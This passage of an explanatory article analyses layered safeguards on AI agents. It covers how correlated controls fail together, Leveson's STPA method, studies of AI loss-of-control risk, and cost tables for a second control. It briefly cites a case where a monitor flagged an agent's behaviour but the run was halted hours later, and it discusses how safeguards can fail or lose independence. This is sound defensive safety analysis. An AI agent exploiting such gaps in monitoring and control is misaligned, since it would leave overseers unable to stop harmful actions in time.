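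Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, objects to this kind of analysis because accidents can come from the way the parts of a system interact, even when no part has failed. A fault tree that lists only failed parts would leave out such accidents, however well the company measured β.

Suppose the employee approves a customer file, notices 20 minutes later that it is the wrong one, and asks to cancel the approval. The IT team processes cancellations every two hours, but the gateway releases the decryption key after one hour, and the contractor opens the file. The employee caught the mistake before the key was released, the team followed its schedule, and the gateway worked as designed. A planted test that credited the employee with the cancellation would record a success even though the contractor had opened the wrong file.

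Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's account of a similar incident. A monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until 2.5 hours after that. A joint table would show that both controls had caught the problem, so a company also needs to record whether and when the harmful action stopped.

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of keeping a system within limits. Analysts apply it through a method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which has four steps:

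1. List the losses to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the people and machines that control each part, the actions they can take and the feedback they receive.
3. Ask how each of those actions could be unsafe, including by coming too late.
4. Trace what could cause the unsafe actions.

For the customer file, the third step might identify "the team cancels the transfer after the gateway has released the key". The fourth step would reveal the mismatch between the two schedules.

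Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapted the method to AI by writing prompts that help analysts find causes in each part of a control system. They tried it on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They argue that systems containing AI can create risk even when every component behaves as intended. They studied only a simple control structure and left systems with several agents for later work.

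Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They rejected fault trees because a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event. They also rejected models that assign a probability to each step, because catastrophic loss of control has never happened and there is no established way to divide it into measurable steps.

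They found that the published policies name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody with the matching authority to reduce it. They also found that ordinary changes in how people work can gradually make safeguards less independent. For example, if two reviewers who once worked separately start asking each other about difficult requests, a β measured in January may be too low by June, even though neither reviewer has done anything wrong.

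STPA has limits too. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would probably identify different hazards from the same documents. The method also gives no probabilities, so a company can't use it to judge whether a second control is worth its cost. A fault tree can include "the cancellation comes too late" as an event once someone has thought of it, so STPA is a good way to find events for the tree. But fault trees still miss interactions that nobody has found and slow changes that can't be split into separate events.

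### Does the decision change?

The company still has to choose a design, so it can calculate the result for a range of β values, including β = 1, where the second control stops none of the harmful requests that the first one missed. This table compares one approval with two diverse controls. As in the earlier comparison of designs, 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, each control misses 10% of those, and the second control adds about $4,750 in false blocks.

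| β | Extra harmful actions stopped | The second control pays if an average harmful action costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | $5,300 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | $5,800 |
| 0.24 | 0.70 | $6,800 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | $10,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | $24,000 |
| 1 | 0 | Never worthwhile |

Suppose a customer file that reaches an attacker costs the company $200,000. The second control is then worthwhile for any β up to about 0.98, so the company can add it without measuring β precisely. If the only danger is a faulty mailing that costs $4,000 to reprint, the second control isn't worthwhile even if the two controls are independent.

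Measuring β matters between these extremes. If a misdirected file costs $8,000, the second control pays for itself only when β is below about 0.37. The 400 planted attacks gave an interval of 0.08 to 0.43, which includes values on both sides of that threshold, so the company can't tell whether the control is worth buying. It could run more tests or choose a control cheap enough to pay for itself across the whole interval.

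Limiting the damage in advance reduces losses even when β is 1. Suppose the company gives the agent only the names and addresses needed for the current mailing, which lowers the cost of a successful attack from $200,000 to $20,000. If all ten harmful requests are attacks, the average loss falls from $200,000 to $20,000 when β is 1, and from about $36,000 to $3,600 when β is 0.1. The reduction is tenfold in both cases because it doesn't depend on any control detecting the attack.

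The combined miss rate can be higher than β = 1 predicts if an attack also raises the controls' own miss rates. Suppose 20% of attacks defeat every control, including the original approval, as a false printer address in the contractor register would. If the rest behave as before with β = 0.1, one approval would let through 28% of all attacks and two diverse controls would let through 21%.

The second control is still worthwhile if an average attack costs more than about $7,200, so the choice of design hardly changes. But the joint miss rate is now about twelve times the original estimate of 1.8%. The company could reasonably use these figures to choose two controls over one, but it shouldn't use the 1.8% to justify giving the agent access to more customer data.
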